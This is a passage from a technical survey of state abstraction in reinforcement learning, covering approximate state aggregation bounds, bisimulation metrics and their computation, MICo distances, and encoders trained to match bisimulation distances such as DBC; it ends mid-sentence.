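If an agent needs predictions as well as values, its designers have to train it for predictions separately. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out that the representations agents learn from rich observations may not preserve the Markov property. To encourage it, they add two training tasks: inferring which action led from one observation to the next, and distinguishing consecutive pairs of observations from non-consecutive ones.

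### Extreme state aggregation

Hutter drops the assumption that the original environment is an MDP and treats the agent's entire history of observations, rewards and actions as its situation. No history repeats, so a table with one row per history would be useless. He instead sorts histories into a finite number of groups and builds a surrogate MDP with one state per group, averaging over the histories in each group with any weights. If all the histories in each group have the same optimal action values, the best policy for the surrogate MDP is also optimal in the original environment, even if the real sequence of groups is nothing like an MDP.

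This makes very coarse groupings possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that every action value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Divide that range into bins of width ε, and put two histories in the same group if the values of each action fall into the same bins. There are only finitely many combinations of bins, however complicated the environment is. Hutter shows that a policy within ε′ of optimal needs at most

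$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

groups, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ at 0.5 and ε′ at 0.1, that comes to 240² = 57,600 groups. The same number is enough for a small maze or for an environment with infinitely many distinct histories.

A bisimulation offers no such limit, because it has to keep whatever affects future rewards and transitions. The same goes for an abstraction that preserves the Markov property of everything the agent observes. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that receives images. If the camera's resolution goes up, predicting the next image takes more states, even if the extra pixels don't help the agent earn reward.

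Hutter's limit grows exponentially with the number of actions. With four actions instead of two, it rises from 57,600 to about 3.3 billion. Majeed and Hutter (2020) avoid this by splitting each choice into a series of binary ones. To choose among four actions, the agent first picks a pair and then one action from that pair. Each original action takes more steps, but the agent has only two options at each step, and the limit grows with the logarithm of the original number of actions.

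Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extended the result to abstractions that relabel actions, as MDP homomorphisms do. They start from Ravindran and Barto's grid world, where cells on either side of a diagonal are approximate mirror images, and alter one cell. Moving up from that cell originally led to a cell with value 3.74, and moving down led to one with value 3.01. They swap the two destinations, then add 0.73γ to the reward for moving up and subtract the same amount from the reward for moving down. These changes leave the action values the same, but the cell's rewards and transitions no longer resemble those of its mirror image. A homomorphism that must match rewards and transitions therefore has to keep the two cells separate, while one that matches only action values can still merge them. If the merged action values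 differ by at most ε, the resulting policy loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ)² in value.

Grouping states by the value of the best action alone would need far fewer groups. Hutter proved that this works if the states in each group have exactly the same value and share an optimal action, which is the a* case. In 2014 he left open whether a small mismatch in values could do only limited harm. Majeed and Hutter report that a policy learned from groups with nearly equal state values can be arbitrarily bad. Matching the values of inferior actions too, which seems redundant in the a* case, makes approximate merging safe.

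### Merging states whose values are nearly equal

Abel and colleagues analyse approximate Q*-irrelevance for ordinary MDPs. Their abstraction may merge two states if the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε. The best policy for the merged MDP then loses no more than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy for the original, the same bound that Hutter had found by a different proof. It takes three steps. First, merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step, and the discounted sum of these errors makes the merged action values wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, an agent that compares two such values may overrate one action and underrate another, so its choice may be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, it may make a mistake of this size at every step, and discounting and adding up all these mistakes divides by 1 − γ again.

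Abel and colleagues tested this on several small environments, including a version of the Taxi task with 626 states. They solved each MDP, then merged states greedily in random order, and repeated this 200 times for each setting of ε in Taxi. With γ at 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20. The bound allows a loss of 16 at ε = 0.02, and a loss of the full 20 from 0.025 upwards. In Taxi, the policy lost no value between 0.02 and 0.025, even though the number of abstract states was already falling. Beyond 0.025 performance dropped sharply. They attribute this to the task, because the taxi earns no reward once the abstraction hides information it needs to complete its trip. Performance did not drop sharply in a randomly generated MDP with 100 states. No two of its states had identical action values, so exact merging removed no states, but as ε increased, the number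 of states and the value of the policy both declined smoothly.

The learning algorithm also affects how much near-merging costs. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, study episodes of H steps and a form of Q-learning that overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, which makes it explore. Over K episodes with M groups of state-action pairs, the total reward it misses is at most on the order of

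$$\sqrt{H^5 M K} + \varepsilon H K$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of original states does not appear. The first term grows more slowly than K, so in the long run the agent loses on the order of ε per step. Other analyses allow a loss of εH per step, and Dong and colleagues note that some common methods really can lose that much, for example if the agent stores its past episodes and learns from random samples of them. An earlier result of a similar kind required the members of a group to have equal values under every policy. Dong and colleagues need them to agree, exactly or nearly, only under the optimal one.

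### Finding the groups without knowing Q*

One objection is that finding states with equal optimal action values requires knowing Q*, and an agent that knew Q* could act optimally without merging any states. Walsh and colleagues call the time needed to find such groups of states "daunting", and think it worthwhile only if the agent can reuse the groups in other tasks. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues formed the groups from an MDP they had already solved.

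Hutter raises the objection himself and answers that an agent can search a large collection of candidate abstractions, using his theorem to guide the search. The agent doesn't have to require that the merged process be Markov, which would rule out many good candidates. But it does have to compare finer and coarser candidates, because the merged MDP always has a consistent solution, even if it has only one state. If merging two groups leaves the calculated values and the best action unchanged, the distinction between them was unnecessary. With unlimited data and at least one exact abstraction among the candidates, an exhaustive search finds a smallest exact one. Real agents have limited data and can't search exhaustively, and Hutter left most of the practical algorithm to future work.

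A rough estimate of Q* can also be enough. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose which yes-or-no facts to give an agent whose decisions people should be able to follow. One such fact is whether the paddle in a video game is to the right of some point. Each set of facts defines a state abstraction that merges all the states in which those facts are the same. They look for the abstraction whose merged states differ least in action value. If every estimated action value is within δ of the true one, the abstraction they select is worse than the best available by at most 4δ. This is because estimated differences between states are off by up to 2δ, which can make the selected abstraction look 2δ better than it is and the best one look 2δ worse.

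An agent can even obtain exact Q*-irrelevance without knowing which function is Q*. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes a set of candidate value functions that includes Q*, and merges two states only if every candidate assigns them the same action values. Since Q* is among the candidates, the merged states must agree on it. The agent then estimates a model of the groups from its data and calculates the best policy. But every wrong candidate can split groups that should have stayed together, so a large set may leave almost nothing merged. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) reduces this problem by considering two candidates at a time. It groups state-action pairs if each of the two functions, after rounding, gives them the same value. It then tests the functions on those groups and keeps one that passes every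 comparison. The amount of data required grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

Bisimulation avoids the circularity altogether, because Dean and Givan's algorithm needs only the rewards and transition probabilities. But its approximate form has a much weaker guarantee. If Abel and colleagues allow merged states to differ by ε in each reward and in the probability of reaching each group, their bound on the loss becomes

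$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1 + \gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where |S| is the number of original states. It grows with the size of the environment because small differences in the probabilities of reaching many groups can add up. For the Taxi task with 626 states, the bound is informative only if ε is below about two millionths.

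## Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation requires exact equality, so a tiny difference in reward stops two states from being bisimilar just as a large one does. If going right from p′ in the eight-state example gave a reward of 1.001 instead of 1, p and p′ would no longer be bisimilar.

The effect can spread to states whose own rewards are equal. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action. States s and t lead to v with slightly different probabilities and otherwise to u, and u never leads to v. All four states are bisimilar if v gives no reward, but no two of them are if v gives any reward, however small.

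A distance between states can express how nearly bisimilar they are. It should be zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, but a distance of 1 for every other pair would meet this requirement and contain no more information than the partition. Ferns and colleagues therefore also want the distance to change smoothly with the rewards and the transition probabilities. For rewards they use the absolute difference. Transitions are harder, because the distance between two distributions over next states should depend on how similar those next states are.

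### The cost of moving probability

The Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, does this. Think of one distribution as supplies of a good at various places and the other as demands for it. Moving one unit from x to y costs d(x,y), and the Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets every demand:

$$W(d)(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{x,y} \lambda(x,y)\, d(x,y)$$

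Here λ(x,y) is the amount that goes from x to y. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to Q(y). Such a plan is called a coupling because it is also a joint distribution for two next states, one drawn from P and the other from Q.

Suppose x and y are 1 apart, and z is 2 away from both. P puts probability 0.6 on x and 0.4 on z, while Q puts 0.5 on y and 0.5 on z. The optimal plan for turning P into Q leaves 0.4 at z, moves 0.5 from x to y, and moves the remaining 0.1 from x to z. The Kantorovich distance is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

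A simpler measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.6 here. It ignores how far apart the states are. If x and y were only 0.001 apart, total variation would still be 0.6, but the Kantorovich distance would fall to about 0.2. The Kantorovich distance also stays informative when two distributions have no states in common. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence may be undefined in that case.

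### Building the metric

The bisimulation metric adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted Kantorovich distance between the next states, and takes the action for which this total is largest:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl( |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W(d)\bigl(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

The distance d appears on both sides of its equation, just as Q* does, and the same method solves both equations. For d, the method starts with every distance at zero, calculates the right-hand side for every pair of states, and repeats the calculation with the new distances.

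This works because each round multiplies any error by at most γ. Suppose two candidate distances differ by at most e for every pair of states. A transport plan moves one unit of probability in total, so its costs under the two candidates differ by at most e, and so do the minimum costs. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to γe, and taking the maximum over actions can't increase it. The calculation is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting point. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2006) shows that the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the size of the first change. If rewards differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, 66 rounds bring every distance to within 0.01 of its final value.

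In the eight-state example, γ is 0.5 and every transition is certain, so the Kantorovich distance is just the distance between the two next states. The calculation takes two rounds:

- p and p′ have the same rewards and both lead to T, so their distance is 0.
- w and u are 2 apart because going left gives 2 in w and nothing in u. Going right leads from r to w and from q to u, so the distance between r and q is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.
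- w and T are also 2 apart. Going right from p gives 1 and leads to T, while going right from r gives 0 and leads to w, so the distance between p and r is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Bisimilar states always have distance zero, which can be shown by induction. The calculation starts with all distances at zero. If bisimilar states still have distance zero after k rounds, they also have distance zero after round k + 1, because they have the same rewards and the same probability of reaching each bisimulation class. A transport plan can therefore move probability only within classes, between states at distance zero.

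Conversely, suppose d(s,t) = 0. Then every action gives the same reward in s and t, and the optimal transport plan moves probability only between states at distance zero. For each action, s and t therefore have the same probability of reaching each group of states at distance zero from one another, so these groups satisfy the definition of bisimulation. If p′ gave a reward of 1.001, its distance from p would be 0.001 rather than 0.

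### What a distance implies about value

States that are close in this metric must have similar optimal values:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

The proof calculates V* in rounds, starting from V₀ = 0. Suppose the inequality holds for Vₙ. The best action may differ between s and t, but two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference for a single action. Let λₐ be the cheapest transport plan for action a. The difference in expected next value is then the sum of λₐ(x,y)(Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)) over all pairs, so

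$$|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a \Bigl( |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma \sum_{x,y} \lambda_a(x,y)\, d(x,y) \Bigr) = d(s,t)$$

The inequality therefore holds in every round and in the limit. The original metric of Ferns and colleagues multiplies the reward difference by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range. With this scaling, the distance must be divided by 1 − γ to bound the difference in value.

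For a single action, the same steps show that Q*(s,a) and Q*(t,a) differ by at most d(s,t). An abstraction that merges only states within ε of each other is therefore approximately Q*-irrelevant, so its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² by Abel and colleagues' bound. Their much weaker bound for approximate bisimulation allows the same error in every transition probability, regardless of the states involved, whereas the metric weights each error by the distance between those states.

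The bound does not cover every policy. The delivery robot that works properly in the red building but never unloads in the grey one gets different values from two depots, even though the distance between them is zero. This matters for learning algorithms that assume the values of all policies vary smoothly with the distance. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that the original bisimulation metric guarantees less than some near-optimal exploration algorithms need.

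The bound also does not work in reverse, because a large distance does not imply a large difference in value. States p and r are 2 apart, but each action has the same optimal value in both. When the agent goes right, it gets 1 more immediately from p and 2 more one step later from r. With a discount factor of 0.5, these differences cancel in the action values (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0), but the metric adds their absolute values (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). State p is closer to T, at a distance of 1, although the agent can earn nothing in T. An agent that estimated p's value from the nearer of r and T would therefore use T, even though r has the same value as p.

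Bad actions can make the bound even looser. States p and v are 3 apart because going left loses 3 in v. If it lost 1,000, they would be 1,000 apart, even though both would still be worth 1.

Ferns and colleagues tested the metric by using it to merge states on a 5 × 5 grid. They chose seed states, grouped every state with a seed within ε of it, and calculated the values of the merged MDP. The theoretical bound on the error was well above the actual error, but the two rose and fell in much the same way as ε changed. They also tried a metric based on total variation, which takes less computation. With γ = 0.9, this metric went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as ε increased.

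### Comparing fewer actions, or different ones

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls the original metric pessimistic because it counts actions that the agent may never take. His on-policy metric considers only what happens under a given policy π. Let r^π(s) be the expected reward in s under π and P^π(·|s) the distribution of next states. Then

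$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = |r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)| + \gamma\, W(d^{\pi})\bigl(P^{\pi}(\cdot|s),\, P^{\pi}(\cdot|t)\bigr)$$

This metric bounds differences in V^π but not in the values of other policies. If the agent changes its policy, the distances change. Under the policy of always going right, the distance between r and q is 0, but it returns to 1 if the agent starts going left at u.

The on-policy metric also compares states without checking which action the policy takes in them. In the four-cell grid, cells A and B are on either side of the goal. Under the optimal policy, the agent goes east from A and north from B. Both moves reach the goal and earn a reward of 1, so the two cells are at distance 0. But they have no optimal action in common, so an agent that merged all states at distance 0 could no longer follow the policy that defined the distance. Merging states at distance 0 under an optimal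 policy therefore does not guarantee π*-irrelevance.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, keep all the actions but don't require their labels to match. They first define a distance between pairs of a state and an action:

$$\delta\bigl((s,a),(t,b)\bigr) = |r(s,a) - r(t,b)| + \gamma\, W(d)\bigl(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,b)\bigr)$$

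For each action in s, they find the closest action in t, and vice versa. The largest of these gaps is the distance between the states:

$$d_{\mathrm{lax}}(s,t) = \max\Bigl( \max_a \min_b \delta\bigl((s,a),(t,b)\bigr),\; \max_b \min_a \delta\bigl((s,a),(t,b)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

where δ is calculated with d = d_lax. This "lax" metric is zero exactly when some MDP homomorphism maps the two states to the same reduced state. It bounds the difference in optimal value at least as tightly as the original metric, but no longer bounds the difference between actions with the same label.

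The next table gives the distance between the states in each of four pairs, with γ = 0.5. Both states in each pair have an optimal value of 1, so a metric that measured only differences in optimal value would give 0 for every pair.

| Pair | Original metric | On-policy metric, optimal policy | Lax metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and r | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| r and q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and v | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

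The lax metric treats the mirror image as equivalent, but the bad action in v affects it as much as it affects the original metric, because no action in p loses close to 3. The on-policy metric is unaffected by that action, so it merges p with v, but it separates p from r because their rewards come at different times. Q*-irrelevance merges p with r and separates p from v, so neither is coarser than the other.

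Taylor and colleagues tested the lax metric on a cross-shaped maze with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8. By symmetry, the 25 cells fall into seven groups, with the centre in one and the four cells at each distance from it in another. As the tolerance increased, the lax metric quickly reduced the maze to about six or seven groups. The original metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

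### A decision problem on pairs of states

Ferns and Precup (2014) proved in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions* that the recursion for d is the equation for the optimal value of a decision problem. The problem involves two copies of the environment, one starting in state s and the other in state t. At each step, a player chooses one action for both copies and receives the absolute difference between their rewards. The copies then move to their next states according to a coupling, which may correlate their random moves but must leave each copy's own transition probabilities unchanged. With the coupling that minimizes the player's discounted total, the highest total the player can achieve is d(s,t).

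For r and q, the player first goes right, which yields 0 and takes the copies to w and u. The player then goes left and receives |2 − 0| = 2, discounted to 1. For p and r, going right yields 1 immediately and takes the copies to T and w. Either action then yields 2, again discounted to 1, for a total of 2.

In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) compare the entire random futures from two starting states in an environment without actions, or in an MDP under a fixed policy. The distance between two futures is the discounted sum of their reward differences. A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs of futures that preserves each starting state's own distribution. The bisimulation metric is, up to the factor of 1 − γ, the smallest expected distance under any coupling that doesn't look ahead, meaning that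 the next state in one future can't depend on later states in the other. They write this minimization as a linear program and use it to develop an algorithm that improves the coupling and the distances together. The usual method solves a complete transport problem for each pair of states in every round.

Solving those transport problems makes the metric slow to compute. In their 2006 experiments, Ferns, Castro and colleagues computed it exactly in 41 seconds for a grid world with 36 states and γ = 0.9, but the exact calculation failed on one with 100 states. They then replaced each distribution with ten random samples, which reduced each transport problem to matching ten points with ten others. This took about ten minutes on the 100-state grid. Merging states by the sampled distances gave nearly the same accuracy as the exact metric on the environments where they could compare the two. If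 all transitions are deterministic, there is no transport problem to solve, and Castro gives an algorithm that starts with all distances at zero and raises them as it samples pairs of transitions. He proves that these estimates converge to the metric.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, uses the decision problem on pairs to find a faster exact method. In a robust MDP, the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The bisimulation metric is the value of a robust MDP in which the agent chooses actions to maximize differences in reward and the adversary chooses couplings to minimize them.

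This has two consequences for how hard the metric is to compute. First, deciding whether two states are at least a given distance apart is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the solution is a choice of action for each pair of states, and a linear program calculates the difference this choice guarantees. Second, for any fixed γ, policy iteration finds the exact metric in polynomial time. The proven upper limit on the number of rounds grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the result leaves open whether a polynomial-time method exists when γ is part of the input. Pérez also shows that robust MDPs in general are at least as hard as parity games, which had no known polynomial-time solution when the paper appeared. This does not show the metric is equally hard, because the metric corresponds to only some robust MDPs.

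Pérez compared the methods on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. With γ at 0.9, the results were:

| Grid | Pairs of states | Repeated application of the recursion | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 625 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 88 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 20 × 20 | 160,000 | more than 2 hours | out of memory |

Policy iteration needed fewer than ten rounds where the standard method took 143, but each of its rounds involves solving one very large linear program. A grid of 400 cells was too large for either method.

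### Independent sampling and the MICo distance

*MICo* (2021) avoids the search for the best coupling by letting the two copies move independently. For a fixed policy π, the MICo distance is

$$U^{\pi}(s,t) = |r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U^{\pi}(s',t')\bigr]$$

where s′ and t′ are independent random next states. An agent can estimate the expectation from pairs of transitions it has already experienced, without solving any transport problem. The MICo distance still bounds the difference in V^π, because the proof of the value bound works for any coupling. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, it equals the on-policy metric.

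With randomness, however, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose going right from a new state g gives no reward and leads to a state h or to T with equal probability. State h gives a reward of 4 and leads to T. If two copies both start in g and move independently, they end up in different states half the time, so U(g,g) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. The Kantorovich distance would be 0, because it would pair the moves so that both copies always land in the same state. *MICo* treats the self-distance as a measure of how widely a state's future is dispersed, and calls distances of this kind "diffuse metrics". The self-distance can still be zero when the future is random, for example if the only random event is that someone repaints the walls.

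Subtracting the average of the two self-distances gives the reduced MICo distance:

$$\Pi U^{\pi}(s,t) = U^{\pi}(s,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(U^{\pi}(s,s) + U^{\pi}(t,t)\bigr)$$

Every state is now at distance 0 from itself, but the value bound no longer holds. Going right from g is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 and T is worth 0. Their MICo distance is also 1, but their reduced distance is 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 0.5, half the difference in value. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a weaker bound. If the variance of the next state's expected reward is never more than σ², then

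$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(t)| \le \Pi U^{\pi}(s,t) + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

The reduced distance has an advantage for neural encoders, which represent states as vectors. Many metrics, even on a finite set of states, do not match the distances between points in a Euclidean space of any dimension. Castro and colleagues show that the reduced distance avoids this problem by starting from a measure of similarity instead. For rewards between −1 and 1, they define

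$$k(s,t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[k(s',t')\bigr]$$

with s′ and t′ again independent. This function is a positive definite kernel, which means that one can assign a vector to each state so that k(s,t) is the inner product of the vectors for s and t. The squared distance between the two vectors is k(s,s) + k(t,t) − 2k(s,t), and this turns out to equal the reduced MICo distance. An exact representation never needs more dimensions than there are states. An approximate one can manage with far fewer: for 1,000 groups of states, 222 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within 50 per cent of the reduced MICo distance.

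## Encoders trained to match bisimulation distances

A camera produces far too many images for an agent to calculate a bisimulation metric pair by pair. From about 2020, researchers instead trained the encoder so that the distance between two encoded images would approximate the bisimulation distance between them. If this works, the encoder should map the red corridor and the grey one to nearly the same vector, even without labels marking colour as irrelevant.

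### Exogenous noise

To check whether an encoder discards the right details, one has to know which details are irrelevant. Luo and colleagues use environments whose state has two parts, a task-relevant state s and noise ξ, with

$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

and a reward that depends only on s and a. The noise is exogenous. It evolves on its own, whatever the agent does, and never affects the reward or the rest of the state. A television playing in the corridor would be an example. They also assume that each observation determines both parts, so an ideal encoder could recover s from what the agent sees. Two observations with the same s are bisimilar whatever the noise.

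A traffic light also changes on its own, but it affects a driving agent's reward, so it is not noise in this sense. The counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid world never affects the reward, and bisimulation ignores it, but it is not exogenous because the agent controls it. Tests with exogenous noise therefore cover only some of the details that bisimulation discards. These tests are popular because the noise is easy to add, for example by playing a video behind a simulated robot.

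### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The best-known method of this kind is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced. The encoder turns an observation s into a vector z = φ(s) of 50 numbers. DBC draws pairs of stored experiences, i and j, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

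$$J(\phi) = \Bigl( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\bigl(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j, a_j)\bigr) \Bigr)^2$$

The first term is the current distance between the two vectors, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other two terms make up the target and follow the recursion for the on-policy metric. They are the difference between the two rewards and the discounted distance between the next vectors that a learned transition model, P̂, predicts. The bars over z mean that training treats these vectors as fixed when it calculates the target, so the encoder changes the distance to fit the target.

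The model predicts a normal distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. DBC compares two such predictions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, a relative of the Kantorovich distance that squares the transport costs, because it has a simple formula for normal distributions:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2} \rVert_F^2$$

Suppose the vectors for the red depot and the grey depot are 0.8 apart. Neither experience gave a reward, the predicted next vectors are 0.4 apart with equal spread, and γ is 0.5. The target is then 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the loss is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, so training moves the two vectors closer together. The target also shrinks as the predicted next vectors get closer.

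DBC updates the encoder, the transition model and the policy in turn. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm in which one network estimates action values and another chooses actions. The errors in the value estimates also train the encoder, so what the encoder keeps depends on both these errors and the metric loss. DBC uses the transition model only to train the encoder, not to plan.

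Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that an agent controls from images. With plain backgrounds, a competing method that learns to reconstruct its observations generally did best. When they filled the background with drifting coloured circles, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods got worse, and with natural videos in the background it did substantially better than the others. They also averaged the images that the encoder had mapped to ten neighbouring vectors. The robot came out sharp and the background blurred, so the images showed the robot in the same pose against different backgrounds.

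Their driving test used a photorealistic simulator. The car had 1,000 time steps to get as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles, and it lost reward for collisions and for steering. After 100,000 training steps, they measured the following averages over 100 drives:

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
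| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict rewards and the encoder's own vector for the next state, without a metric loss. Its crashes were less severe than DBC's, but it travelled a shorter distance. With only three training runs per method, the comparison is weak evidence at best.

### Which features the encoder should keep

Zhang and colleagues also describe in causal terms what an ideal encoder of this kind would keep. A variable is a causal ancestor of the reward if it affects the reward directly or through a chain of other variables. If a car's reward depends on its speed and its speed depends on the slope of the road, then both speed and slope are ancestors, but the clouds are not. Changing a variable that is not an ancestor doesn't affect present or future rewards, so the bisimulation distance between the old state and the new one is zero. An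 encoder that matched the distances exactly would ignore such variables, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it would encode all the ancestors. It should then also work for a new reward whose ancestors are all ancestors of the old one. An encoder trained for walking should work for running but not for picking up objects, which it would have learned to ignore.

To test this, they trained an encoder on the task of making a two-legged robot walk, froze the encoder, and trained new policies on top of it for standing and running. Over ten runs of each task, the agent learned both with the frozen encoder. This is a fairly easy test, since standing and running depend on the same body and much the same variables as walking. They did not try a reward that depends on something the encoder should have discarded.

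The theory's guarantee also does not fully apply to DBC, because Zhang and colleagues' proof uses the metric that compares states under every action, whereas DBC's loss compares them only under actions that the agent took. In the eight-state example, an encoder that matched the on-policy distances for the optimal policy would merge p and v, which differ only in the reward for going left. If a new reward later made going left worthwhile in one of them, the agent could not tell which one it was in, even though the difference between them had always affected reward.

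### Vectors that collapse or grow without limit

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found two ways DBC's training can fail. They first note that its loss departs from the metric whose existence earlier work had proved. The loss uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, measures current and predicted vectors with different norms, and relies on a learned model. The proof that there is exactly one solution covers none of these changes.

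The learned model can make the vectors grow without limit. Suppose its predictions for two observations are always 1.2 times as far apart as the current vectors. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are equal, the target is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the current distance, so each update increases both the distance and the next target. True bisimulation distances never exceed the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore force all vectors, including the predicted ones, into a ball with this diameter.

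Collapse is the opposite failure, in which the encoder maps all observations to nearly the same point. It is most likely when rewards are sparse. Until the agent finds a reward, the reward difference is zero for every pair of observations, so an encoder that gives them all the same vector minimizes the loss. The policy then receives the same input everywhere, so the agent is less likely to find the reward that could separate the vectors. The original metric avoids this because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those that would lead to the reward.

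The effect also appears in milder form once the agent does find some reward. Suppose transitions are deterministic, and draw pairs of states independently from those that the policy visits in the long run. Their successors have the same average distance as the original pairs, so the recursion for the on-policy metric gives

$$\text{average distance} = \frac{\text{average reward difference}}{1-\gamma}$$

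Suppose γ is 0.9, half of the visited states give a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. The average reward difference is then 0.5 and the average distance is 5. If only one state in a hundred gives the reward, the average difference is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, and the average distance is about 0.2, so a small error in the learned distances matters far more.

To counter collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly. They also train the encoder so that another network can infer, from two successive vectors, which action the agent took. Inferring actions requires information about whatever the agent can control, whether or not it affects the reward, so this training would push the encoder to keep the grid world's counter, which bisimulation ignores.

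They tried these changes on a pole-balancing task, after shrinking the range of angles that earns reward to 1 per cent of its usual size. Plain SAC solved the task, but failed once they added enough irrelevant random numbers to its observations. The original DBC did badly even without these numbers, while DBC with bounded vectors and the extra reward solved the task with and without them. On a sparse-reward pole task learned from images with video backgrounds, the original DBC made no progress.

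Collapse remained a problem for later methods. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that when agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data, missing transitions are particularly harmful to the estimated distances. They also rescaled the rewards to avoid collapse. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences between observed rewards with differences between predicted rewards, so that the distances do not all become zero when the agent sees no reward.

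### What sampling does to the distances

Even without collapse, a network does not learn the distances in the definition. The metric methods that Luo and colleagues examine all use on-policy distances, which are guaranteed to ignore noise only if the policy ignores it too. Even an optimal policy may depend on noise. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later are equally good, so an optimal policy may choose the first when the walls are red and the second when they are grey. Two states that differ only in wall colour are then as far apart as p and r, and an encoder that reproduced this distance would have to keep the colour.

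The agent also learns from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of its policy, so the sampled rewards and actions do not match the policy that the metric is supposed to describe. Random actions cause a further error. The definition takes the difference between two expected rewards, but DBC's loss averages the differences between individual rewards. If the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in some state, the expected reward there is 0.5 and its difference from itself is zero. Two independent samples, however, differ by 0.5 on average, so the loss pushes copies of the same state apart. A later method called RAP corrects for this by subtracting the variances of the rewards:

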